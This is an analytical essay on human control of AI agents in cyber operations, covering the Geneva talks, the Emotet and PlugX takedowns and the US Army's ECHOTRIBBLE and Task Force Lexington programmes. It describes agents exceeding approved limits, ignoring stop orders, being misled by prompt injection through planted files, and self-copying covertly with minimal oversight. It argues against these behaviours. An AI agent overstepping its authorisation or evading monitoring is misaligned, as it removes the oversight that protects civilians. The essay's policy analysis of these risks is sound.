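The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether negotiations would start, but it failed to. Magnus Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, follows the successive drafts closely in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included negotiation and "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past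 three both were gone.

The states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would bind them. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports 128 parties, and any one of them can block a binding text because they decide by consensus. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome of the talks to opposition from the United States and Russia.

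During the week, the delegates also disputed, but did not settle, whether a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary. If a protocol codified a duty of human control, supporters could say that the duty already binds everyone, but if states had to create the duty, Jensen would have been right that it did not exist.

It also left open whether an instrument would cover cyber operations. The talks, held under a convention on conventional weapons, have concentrated on *lethal* autonomous weapons. An agent that opens breakers in a hospital's power supply might fit a broad definition of such a weapon, but one that stops a supply server and hurts nobody probably would not.

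### Declarations by governments

Political declarations on military AI cover more kinds of system than the Geneva talks but demand less. One that the United States launched in 2023, and that more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force. Both are broad enough to cover a military's cyber operations, but they apply less clearly to civilian intelligence agencies such as GCHQ or the CIA, which carry out some of the same work.

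The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but both its 2012 and 2023 versions exclude autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of AI at a meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions neither weapons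 nor military decisions.

Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. An official who approved a campaign in January would count as "involved" in whatever an AI agent did in June. President Biden and Xi were more specific in 2024, when they agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

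| Statement | What it says about people | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva guiding principles, 2019 | They retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons | Mentioned only as a threat to weapons |
| American-led declaration, 2023 | They can switch off a system that misbehaves | Covered if they are a military use of AI |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | They have appropriate involvement | Covered if they are a military use of AI |
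| Geneva review conference, 2026 | Nothing settled | Undecided |
| Bessent on the Shenzhen talks, 2026 | They take part in military decisions | Not mentioned; a quiet intrusion may not be a "major" operation |
| Xi at the Shenzhen talks, 2026 | They control AI | Not mentioned |

None of these statements creates a binding duty to have a person approve a cyber operation, but they show how much governments are willing to say publicly. The ICRC continues to press for more. On 24 November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Her wording is broad enough to include software.

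### Ethical arguments when nobody is killed

Most of the ethical arguments for requiring a human decision come from philosophers who were thinking about killing. A cyber operation may do no more than stop a server for a day, so each argument needs to be reexamined for cyber operations.

One argument concerns *responsibility gaps*. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who had not chosen the act, and pointless to blame the machine. He thought it wrong to wage war with weapons if nobody could be held responsible for what they did. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* finds a similar problem with hacking agents, because responsibility is spread across the user, the company behind the model and the developers of the surrounding software. It identifies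 three kinds of uncertainty about such agents: how they will decide, what their actions will affect, and who will use them.

A state can largely remove the uncertainty about who used the agent, because it knows which unit ran it. It can also name an officer who will answer for the operation. It would still be unfair to blame that officer for something they could neither foresee nor stop, so the argument still supports giving them real information and control. The argument has some force even when the only damage is a stopped server, since the owner deserves an explanation and perhaps compensation. But the state can meet much of that need by investigating and paying for the damage. The legal scholar Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative measures of this kind for cases where nobody had the intent that most crimes require.

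The argument from respect is narrower. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people, partly because they are not mortal themselves. On this view, a person who is about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is. Critics reply that people killed by artillery and sea mines have never been given such a decision. Even if the argument holds for killing, it has little bearing on stopping a server unless doing so predictably endangers someone, as shutting down the dialysis company would. An agent that counted the patients only as a 36-hour delivery delay would be doing what Heyns objected to.

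An agent can misjudge who owns a server or how an ally will react, and those errors are serious even if no one dies and the victim restores everything from backups. An agent inside an adversary's network also gets most of its information from machines the adversary controls, a problem that is less common with a drone's camera. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns about indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A defender could leave a file that labels a hospital's computer as an army one, and the agent might accept the label.

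This is the most useful argument for peacetime operations, but also the least permanent, because it will favour agents if they become better than officers at detecting such tricks. It also supports human review only where the officer knows something the agent doesn't or is harder to fool, since an officer who reads the same planted file may be fooled too.

### Agents that interpret their orders

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that human judgment can become ineffective even where a person formally makes the decision. She is writing about agents that combine battlefield data and help to manage a battle. She identifies four features that make agents built on language models attractive to armies: they take the initiative, interpret unclear information, set their own sub-goals, and carry forward what they have learned. In her view,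 the same features displace the judgment of the people the agents work for.

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells the agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent chooses the sensors and decides how to treat conflicting reports and what counts as good evidence. It can also decide when to consult a person. By the time the commander receives an answer, the agent has already made the main judgments behind it. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, though she considers a ban unrealistic.

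Lateral movement is a good test of her argument because it consists of many small interpretations. Suppose the agent in the invented operation is ordered to "reach the server that schedules the army's supplies". On the first machine it enters, it finds a password for an account called "logistics". It assumes the account is the army's, but it belongs to a contractor. It tries the password on three servers that nobody mentioned to it. The password works on one, so the agent sets itself the goal of getting an administrator's password there and records in its notes that this is the army's network. Forty steps later, it asks an officer for permission to enter the scheduling server.

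The officer can refuse, but the agent made the important mistake at the first step, when it identified the contractor's network as the army's. Every later step relied on that identification, and the request for approval probably repeats it. Davidovic seems right here. If a person is asked to approve only after the agent has decided whose machines it is in, the agent has still made that decision, however senior the person is.

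One good objection is that commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, as Ekelhof's pilot did. But a commander can question an analyst, or ask a second one who has not seen the first one's conclusions, whereas a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first one's mistake. Another good objection is that most lateral movement requires no judgment that ought to be a person's. If two servers belong to the same army unit and do the same job, it hardly matters to anyone outside the unit which one the agent tries first. Davidovic limits her claim to certain agents in lethal settings, so it would be a stretch to use it against delegating all of these choices.

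Her argument therefore works better as a guide to where a person should decide than as a case for ruling out agents in cyber operations. People can establish in advance which addresses belong to the army and let the agent move freely among them. When it pauses at a machine whose owner is unclear, as the agent in the Dutch example would have to, it should show the officer the evidence on both sides. An agent that may not interpret is less useful, but a unit that lets it interpret has to accept that software is deciding who the target is.

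### What a state and a commander answer for

A government can't avoid responsibility by leaving a decision to an agent. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own, even if an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. A military unit or an intelligence agency is an organ, and the agent is its tool, so the state can hardly be excused because the software disobeyed. It has to stop the wrongful act and make full reparation for the injury.

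A state is responsible for an operation whether a human or an agent chose the target, but only if the operation broke one of the state's obligations. Some obligations depend on purpose. If an agent interrupted hospital deliveries by mistake, that would probably not be coercive intervention, though it might violate sovereignty. A state is also responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control, but it is less certain that the state is responsible when the company's agent goes beyond those instructions.

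An individual commander's criminal liability is narrower and depends on knowledge and control. *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth's report on an expert panel, traces the American doctrine to the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let his conviction stand for failing to control troops who had committed atrocities. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I now covers superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not do what they could to prevent or punish it.

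This doctrine doesn't fit an AI agent neatly. It makes a commander liable for a subordinate's crime, but an agent can't commit a crime because machines have no legal liability. Prosecutors would have to show either that a human subordinate had committed a crime, for example an operator who saw the agent attacking a hospital and let it continue, or that the commander was directly guilty. Direct guilt for an excessive attack generally requires knowing that it would cause excessive harm, so a commander who was merely careless in trusting an agent might escape conviction even if civilians suffered the same harm. The law of war crimes would not apply in peacetime.

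Bobenrieth's panel nevertheless thought that commanders who use autonomous systems must weigh the risks beforehand and watch for signs of unintended behavior. US Army regulations are also broader than criminal law. Under them, commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", so a commander who escapes prosecution may still lose the command.

An agent's log can make it hard to decide what a commander knew. Suppose the agent recorded that the next machine belonged to a dialysis supplier, and nobody read the entry until the hospitals complained. The commander had the information in one sense, because it was on the unit's computer, but a court might doubt that the commander should have known about one line among 40,000. The court would have much less reason for doubt if the agent had sent the duty officer a warning. A commander who turned off such warnings to avoid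 knowing would be in a worse position, because that was the commander's own decision.

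## The Emotet and PlugX removals and the decision to end an operation

A commander who reads an agent's warning in time still has to decide whether to stop the operation. Ending an operation also involves deciding what to do when the authority for it runs out and what to leave on the computers it has changed. The police operations against the Emotet and PlugX malware show how governments have handled these decisions. Neither is known to have involved an AI agent, but in both, software changed thousands of strangers' computers without anyone approving each machine.

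### Emotet and the date in the police file

Emotet was criminal malware that spread by email. Its operators used it to install other malicious programs and sold access to infected machines to ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide between April 2020 and January 2021, with over 45,000 apparently in the United States.

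In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, put its own file where the malware looked for updates. FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) explains in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that this file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers with a list of police servers. Emotet tried to contact its servers about every 15 minutes, so infected computers fetched the file themselves. The police servers recorded the infected computers' internet addresses and passed nothing on.

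The file also contained a date for removing Emotet, 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, report that the date was first misread as 25 March because the code counts months from zero. According to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the removal ran at 1 p.m. by each computer's own clock. The BKA had said it wanted to collect evidence and identify affected computers, so that their owners could clean them up properly.

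Prosecutors in Frankfurt relied on an order that one of them, Bertram (2022), calls "hybrid" in *Gefangen im Netz*. It combined seizure with the use of technical means and extended to newly discovered systems because Emotet's infrastructure kept changing. Bertram reports that the police redirected more than 50,000 systems. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives roughly one million, which seems to be the size of the whole network of infected machines. The police passed the addresses to national computer emergency teams, which were to find the internet providers so that the providers could tell their customers.

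### PlugX and its nine warrants

PlugX lets hackers control a computer and copy its files. The FBI attributes one version to Mustang Panda, a group it says the Chinese government paid. This version spread through USB devices and received commands from a single server, whose address was written into the malware's code. French police had control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The French security company Sekoia.io had found that the server could send a command that made the malware delete itself.

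The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes the procedure for removing PlugX. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its internet address and, if the computer was in the United States, sent the deletion command. PlugX then deleted its files and the settings that made it start with the computer, wrote a short script and shut down. The script removed the program, its folder and then itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions or transmit any of the owner's content. Newman's affidavit on Emotet does not describe a comparable test.

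A federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024 and reissued it for 14 days at a time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, after the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At an average of 33 a day, an officer could have approved each deletion, but would have had little to consider except an internet address. The warrants already defined the targets as American computers with this version of PlugX that contacted the server and answered its request.

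The FBI asked the court to delay notice to owners until 11 January 2025, because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. It planned to notify internet providers, ask them to inform their customers, and publish a general notice online. The number of owners who heard from their provider isn't public.

### What officers must do when a warrant expires

Both American applications relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Since December 2016, the rule has let a magistrate judge authorise remote searches of computers outside the judge's own district if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if the case concerns damaged computers in at least five districts. The FBI used the provision on damaged computers for Emotet and PlugX.

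The rule's text, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, gives officers at most 14 days to carry out a warrant. They must record the exact date and time they carried it out, prepare an inventory of what they seized, and promptly return the warrant and inventory to the judge. After a remote search, they must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, though a judge can delay this where a statute allows it.

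When the warrant period ends, officers have to stop searching and altering computers and account for what they did. They may continue to study data they copied before then. To search or alter more computers, they need another warrant, so an officer must show grounds for a search again and a judge must decide again whether to approve it. Rule 41 doesn't require officers to undo their changes or finish cleaning every infected machine.

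Emotet shows how software can outlast the authority for using it. Three American warrants covered the distribution of the police file until 19 February 2021, and by then about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it. On 22 February Newman applied for another 14 days, which would have ended around 8 March. But the file was due to remove Emotet on 25 April. Newman's affidavit describes the new keys and server list but doesn't mention the removal. Unless the FBI obtained later warrants, its authority had expired about seven weeks before the removal.

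The FBI could answer that the German police had distributed the file. Newman sought the warrant only "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court treated the work of the FBI and the German police as a joint venture. The FBI could also argue that a warrant is carried out when the computer receives the file, but that would let an agent with a 14-day warrant plant software on the last day and let it act for months. An approval for an agent should set deadlines for both installing its software and the software's effects.

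### Four decisions about ending

The word "termination" covers at least four decisions, and people made them at different times in these operations:

| Decision | Emotet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|
| Stop because something is going wrong | No emergency stop reported | No emergency stop reported; the FBI could withhold further commands |
| End because the aim is met | Police fixed the removal date in advance | Automatic on each computer; people reconsidered the whole operation at each renewal |
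| End because authority expires | American judges set the limit in advance; the German limit is not public | Judges set each limit in advance; officers decided near the end whether to ask for more time |
| Choose what to remove or leave | Decided in advance, when police wrote the file | Decided in advance, when the FBI chose the command and a judge approved it |

Someone can specify in advance which signs of trouble should stop an operation, but a person or a machine has to notice them at the time. That is also true of the duty to cancel an attack in war. With PlugX, officers could have stopped sending commands if computers had begun to fail, but this would not have helped computers that had already carried them out.

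Deciding that an aim has been met is harder for a whole operation than for one machine, where PlugX either deletes itself or doesn't. The FBI agent who applied for the ninth warrant stated that numerous computers were still infected, and the Justice Department's announcement gives no reason for stopping after that warrant. The operation seems to have ended because its authority expired and nobody renewed it. The British duty to cancel a warrant, by contrast, can end an operation that still has months of authority left.

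Both operations left some malware behind. The PlugX command has no step for cleaning USB devices, so an infected one could presumably bring the malware back. The Emotet file did not remove other malware that the criminals had already installed. Bertram says that Emotet's own program stayed on the computers in quarantine, while the Malwarebytes analysis found a failed attempt to move a file to another folder during the removal. It is therefore unclear whether the police meant to leave everything that remained. An owner who doesn't know that the police removed malware has no reason to look for the rest.

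The removal also did not stop Emotet's operators permanently. In November 2021 Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI (2021), warned that large waves of Emotet spam were likely to return soon.

### Changing a computer without the owner's consent

The police in these operations altered private property without asking the owners. Before the 2016 change to Rule 41, EPIC objected in its *FRCP Rule 41 Amendments Testimony* that remote searches weaken two traditional protections, notice and the presence of an officer. Someone whose house is searched will normally see the police or find a copy of the warrant, but a computer's owner may never learn of a remote search if the internet provider ignores the FBI's request to notify them. An owner who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* lists this obstacle to judicial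 review among the objections, along with destructive searches and the difficulty of describing precisely which computers a warrant covers.

The FBI replies that owners are typically unaware of the infection, that early notice would help the hackers, and that the command affects only the malware. This argument is fairly persuasive for PlugX. The warrants also described a precise class of computers, much like the British example of devices that had connected to a certain server. The need for secrecy is a weaker reason for Emotet, because the authorities announced the takeover almost three months before the removal. Owners who received a notice in that time could clean their own computers, but the official accounts describe no way for them to refuse the removal.

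The legal basis is also open to dispute. Rule 41 allows officers to "seize or copy" information, and the FBI treats deleting malware as seizing it. In Germany, *Emotet-Takedown*, published by the digital rights site Netzpolitik, argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the measures needed legal review regardless of their success. An order to seize evidence is an awkward basis for removing malware, because deleting a program from a victim's computer doesn't preserve any evidence.

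Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a German government bill from June 2026, would explicitly allow the federal police forces to read, delete and alter dangerous data on other people's systems. For the Federal Police, a court order for the more intrusive measures on private systems would have to state when they end. The police would also have to reverse their changes when a measure ended, unless this was technically impossible or would defeat the measure's purpose. Sven Herpig, who studies cyber security policy, wants the government to spell out the risks, including unintended collateral damage, before it expands such powers.

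No test can cover every configuration of thousands of unknown computers. Police can reduce the risk by working with volunteers first, as the FBI did when it developed its method for the 2023 operation against the Russian spying tool Snake. Police cannot realistically get consent from every owner when they know only an internet address. It is more reasonable to demand that owners be told afterwards what changed and what may still be on the machine.

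Such operations have become common. The FBI removed intruders' backdoors from private Microsoft Exchange email servers in April 2021. In June 2026 an international operation cleaned nearly 15,000 websites infected with SocGholish malware, according to CyberScoop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports another court-authorised removal in November, from over 100 servers.

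### Letting an agent stop but not continue

If an AI agent had run the PlugX removal, the FBI could have let it stop by itself if test computers began to fail after the command, or if an infected machine seemed to belong to a hospital. The FBI would not have needed a warrant to stop. If the agent had stopped for a bad reason, some computers would have stayed infected for longer while an officer looked into it, but the officer could then have restarted the removal.

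An agent should not, however, decide for itself to continue past a limit, because the limit exists so that someone outside the operation will look at it again. On 3 January 2025 an agent might have concluded, correctly, that many computers were still infected and that the command was safe. The FBI had made much the same case for earlier renewals, and each time a judge had to accept it. An agent that carried on because it found its own argument convincing would be making the judge's decision, however good its reasoning. The same applies to an agent with permission to enter 50 machines that finds a good reason to enter a 51st.

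Letting an agent stop an operation works only as an extra safeguard. Officers still have to watch for problems the agent can't recognise, and the agent must not be able to override their order to stop. An agent can reasonably resume after a brief loss of connection if it is still within its approved limits. But if it stopped because it had reached a limit or the facts had changed, a person should decide whether it may resume.

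A good objection is that an adversary could learn what makes the agent stop and plant false signs of a hospital on every server. This would mostly just delay a police operation, but in a war it could ruin an attack that soldiers were relying on. That risk doesn't give the agent a reason to exceed its limits, but a commander might want some signs to alert an officer without stopping the agent, and should choose those signs in advance.

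### A system left half altered

Stopping an operation abruptly can cause harm. For example, an agent with a warrant to replace an infected system file on a clinic's server might delete the file but not have time to install a clean one before the warrant expires. If the agent stops there, the server may not start again, and the clinic may be worse off than it was with the malware.

For such an agent, "stop" should mean starting nothing new and leaving the current machine in a working state, either by finishing the change or by reversing it. Whoever approves the operation also has to approve this. The agent should keep a copy of the old file until the new one works, and should not begin on a machine unless it has time to finish. Rule 41 limits the period to 14 days, so the safety margin has to fit within it. If the slowest test took two minutes, the agent could start no new machines in the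 last five minutes of the warrant, which is about 0.025 percent of a 14-day period.

If work on a machine still overruns the warrant's 14 days, the agent should alert an officer at once, and the officer can ask for a new warrant by telephone, which Rule 41 permits. If waiting would endanger patients, there is a strong case for approving a brief repair of that one machine in advance, though an American judge may not be able to authorise it past the 14 days. The exception has to be limited to work already under way on a single machine, because otherwise an agent could treat every computer still infected as part of an unfinished job.

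Giving up a server can also be dangerous. PlugX accepts commands from whoever controls the address in its code, so if the police gave up that address, a new holder might be able to control any computers the police had not yet cleaned. Someone has to decide who will keep the address after the removals end.

In the invented operation, the army's server is down and the agent still has access to the dialysis company. The agent can stop using that access without asking anyone. An officer with authority over the operation has to decide whether to keep the access for another attack next week, because keeping it would continue the operation. Removing the agent's software would change the company's systems again, and a mistake could interrupt deliveries to the hospitals. The officer should therefore approve the clean-up plan before the agent enters the company's network, including what the agent should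 do if it loses its connection halfway through.

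## US Army Cyber Command's AI agents in 2026

US Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries. It wants AI agents that choose many of their own steps, unlike the software in the Emotet and PlugX removals, which followed fixed instructions. In 2026 it was pursuing this through two efforts with very different amounts of human control. Task Force Lexington trains agents to work alongside soldiers, and a board decides which tasks the agents may do alone. A programme called ECHOTRIBBLE seeks agents that move through networks and disable targets with "minimal human oversight".

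### Task Force Lexington and its governance board

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs that people do in its units. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* describes a group of eight to ten civilians and service members that had agents copying human workflows within about 45 days. The agents' roles include data engineer, host analyst (examining individual computers for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analyst (studying ways into a target). By August the command had 17 teams searching the Defense Department's network for intruders every day, and agents were also acting as attackers in tests.

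The command trains an agent much as it trains a recruit. The agent practises in a closed test environment, people correct its mistakes, and then it starts work on the Army's real network. In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says the plan is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), soldiers watch an agent do a routine task, and a governance board within the command decides whether it may do that task without them.

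At a conference in October, Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". The agents may have more freedom than this suggests. Ceder reports that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily and did not operate alone. If an agent works for a day between check-ins, people are at best on the loop during that time, meaning they can monitor the agent and intervene but don't approve each action. The command hasn't published a list of decisions for which its agents must wait for human approval.

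Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is encouraging, but they have had few chances to stray, because their permissions are narrow and people check their work.

The command is moving faster than it planned a year earlier. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article by the command's spokeswoman, gave 2033 as the date for "semi-autonomous digital agents". It also mentioned an AI governance board, whose first case was a program that reviews documents. This may be the same board that now decides when agents can work unsupervised.

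### What is known about ECHOTRIBBLE

Much of the information about ECHOTRIBBLE comes from the Army's contracting partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center in Augusta, Georgia, which runs the programme with Army Cyber Command's technology centre. According to the public records reviewed in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Innovation Center presented the idea to 43 people from 29 organisations on 24 June. Companies submitted 65 papers, five companies gave presentations in early October, and the assessors picked one on 8 October. The Innovation Center has not named the company.

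The slides from June, which are also public, include an example in which the software starts from a laptop, discovers three neighbouring devices, one running Windows and two made by Apple, and builds a version of itself to suit each. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That looks optimistic, since the company was still waiting for a contract in October, and six months after its bid was chosen would be April 2027. It isn't publicly known whether a prototype has arrived.

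MadRobot's *The US Army wants AI agents that hack its enemies* (2026) quotes the public notice to companies, which describes an agent that should run in memory without leaving files, disguise the names of its processes, contact its operators through "covert, low-bandwidth beaconing" and clean up after itself. The agent should spread only on "configured conditions or predefined triggers". The notice mostly uses defensive terms, such as "anomaly detection".

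*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a question-and-answer paper for companies, obtained by The Intercept, which states that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The paper defines neutralising a target as "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". This definition covers both pausing a program for an hour, which may do little harm, and deleting it, which could stop a machine for days. An officer might well approve one and refuse the other.

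According to *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Biddle's report, the agents would work almost like a computer worm, report back as little as possible and effectively self-destruct once finished. Army Cyber Command did not respond to Biddle's questions, including how it would prevent accidental damage. No later reply was public by early December.

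Eubank's statement about humans in the loop is consistent with this, because he was describing current work. Four days earlier, the assessors had picked a bid for software that did not yet exist.

| Decision | Task Force Lexington | ECHOTRIBBLE, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Known work is mainly on the Defense Department's own network | People set triggers; the agent also identifies "other potential targets" |
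| Exploit | Not public | Not public |
| Next machine | People check an agent's work before it moves to the next task | The agent moves when a preset condition is met |
| Effect | People remain responsible for the risk | The agent disables or deletes, apparently without another approval |
| Ending | Not public | The agent removes itself under preset rules |

Even when a software specification calls for "minimal human oversight," the American rules that applied to Glowing Symphony's successors would still require someone with authority to order the mission. But those rules don't establish how much of the mission the software may decide, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't either, because it excludes cyberspace.

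### What a trigger decides in advance

A trigger pairs a condition with an action the agent takes if it finds that condition. Whoever writes the trigger chooses both, and the agent decides only whether the condition is met. How much discretion this leaves the agent depends on the trigger's wording.

The notice calls for "rule-based or prompt-driven logic", and these could produce very different triggers. If the officer in the invented operation writes a rule to stop the scheduling program when a machine's serial number is on a given list and the date is before 30 November, the agent has almost nothing to interpret. But if the officer writes a prompt to neutralise any machine that helps to schedule the army's supplies, the agent has to interpret "helps". The dialysis company sells goods to the army and has a connection to its logistics network, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the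 company's ordering system qualifies, even though the officer never considered the company.

The rule would match the serial number even if the army had given the machine to a hospital last week. The officer could add a second condition, such as that the scheduling program must have run in the past 24 hours. Each extra condition makes a wrong match less likely, but only if somebody foresaw that kind of mistake.

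An operation like this also needs at least two triggers, one for causing the effect and one for spreading. The public notice mentions triggers in connection with spreading, while Biddle's documents describe triggers that determine what and where to attack. The difference mattered in Stuxnet, which sabotaged only machines with a particular arrangement of industrial equipment but spread under much looser conditions. Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, nearly all of them of no interest to Stuxnet's makers. The spread helped to expose the operation.

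Copying makes it harder to know what an approval covers. In the Army's example, one laptop leads to three more devices. If each copy made three others, there would be 88,573 copies after ten rounds. The agents can't reliably stop at a total of 100, because copies that are out of contact can't count one another. Each copy can instead carry its own limit, which works without communication. If no copy may make more than three others and the chain ends after four rounds, there can be at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 copies. An officer who approves a self-copying agent should be able to see that maximum and a list of the networks where copying is allowed.

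### Agents that seldom report

ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to report very little, because a defender could notice any transmission. A human probably cannot be on the loop for such an agent.

Suppose an agent can report to its operators and receive orders only every six hours, the interval for updates to headquarters in Glowing Symphony. If it finds a target just after one contact, it reports the target six hours later and receives an officer's answer six hours after that. The officer can prevent the effect only if the agent waits those 12 hours before acting. If it moved as fast as the agent in the Dutch example, it would enter another 144 machines in that time.

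Operators would therefore be on the loop for anything that takes a day, but out of the loop for almost everything else. A short, disguised message may also have room for little more than "target found". The officer would then know even less than GTG-1002's reviewers, who could read Claude's reports.

Even with rare contact, a human can still be in the loop at one or two important points. The agent could move within an approved part of the network by itself, then stop before the effect and wait for an operator's answer. Waiting takes time and prolongs the danger of discovery, but it requires only two short messages. The planned covert, low-bandwidth link could support this if the Army chooses to use it that way.

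An agent on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, can't ask an operator for approval. The officer therefore has to make the entire human decision when approving the agent's limits, and has to be willing to accept everything the agent could do within them before it expires. That seems possible when the limits are a list of ten military machines, but much less so when the agent identifies targets by itself.

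If an agent reports little and then deletes itself, it may be impossible to find out what it did. An investigator checking whether it had damaged a clinic would have only the victim's machines to examine, and the victim is unlikely to offer them. Before deleting itself, the agent could send home a compressed record of each machine it changed or, if it had no connection, leave an encrypted record for later. Both methods leave traces that a defender might find, but a commander who gives up the record to avoid detection should at least make that choice knowingly.

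### Approving a kind of task

The governance board asks whether an agent is good enough to do a kind of task alone. On the Army's own network, that may be nearly the only question anyone needs to ask, because one set of logs is much like another, the Army owns the computers, and someone in the Army can reconnect a laptop if the agent wrongly isolates it.

An attack on a foreign server requires a second decision, because the same action can be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another. If the board approved "disabling servers" as a task, someone would still have to decide which servers, for what purpose and at what risk to other people. In American doctrine, target approval covers those questions, and the board can't replace it by testing the agent more thoroughly.

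The board's evidence is also limited for the question it does ask. If the board watches 300 runs of a task without seeing a mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does the task 2,000 times a day would make about 20 mistakes a day. Results from the Army's network also may not carry over to an adversary's, since the adversary can set up its machines to mislead the agent.

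A sensible arrangement would combine the two kinds of approval. The board would certify that an agent can, for example, recognise a certain database and stop it cleanly, and an officer would then decide which machines the agent may do this on. It isn't public whether the board will review ECHOTRIBBLE.

### Speed, scale and broken links

The Army's main argument for more autonomy is speed. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army held a wargame in July with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary used AI to attack the Army's networks repeatedly, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond. Eubank concluded that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic. He asked his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", which might allow agents more freedom as the threat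 grows.

This argument is convincing for defence, where the attacker sets the pace. If an intruder's agent can cross a network in minutes, an officer who needs half an hour to approve disconnecting a server will act too late to protect it. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to build agents that take such defensive actions automatically.

The case is weaker for attack, since the attacker usually picks the moment. The American government spent months approving Glowing Symphony, and Sandworm spent more than six months inside Ukrainian electricity companies before it opened any breakers. Speed becomes important once the intruder is inside and the defender's agents are looking for it. An agent that waits 12 hours for permission to leave a machine may be found and removed first. That risk supports letting the agent hide, move within approved limits or delete itself without asking. It is a weak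 reason to let the agent choose the target, because people can do that before the intrusion begins.

Eubank told Ceder's audience that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That example may not be typical, and it concerns only analysis. If mapping an enemy network takes two days, officers have more time to decide what to attack, and a slow approval takes up a larger share of the operation.

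A shortage of staff is a separate argument for giving agents more autonomy. Eubank calls agents the fastest and easiest way to add to the command's staff, and an officer who had to watch ten networks couldn't approve each step. But an officer can supervise more agents if the agents have narrower limits, so the shortage is also a reason to write the limits carefully.

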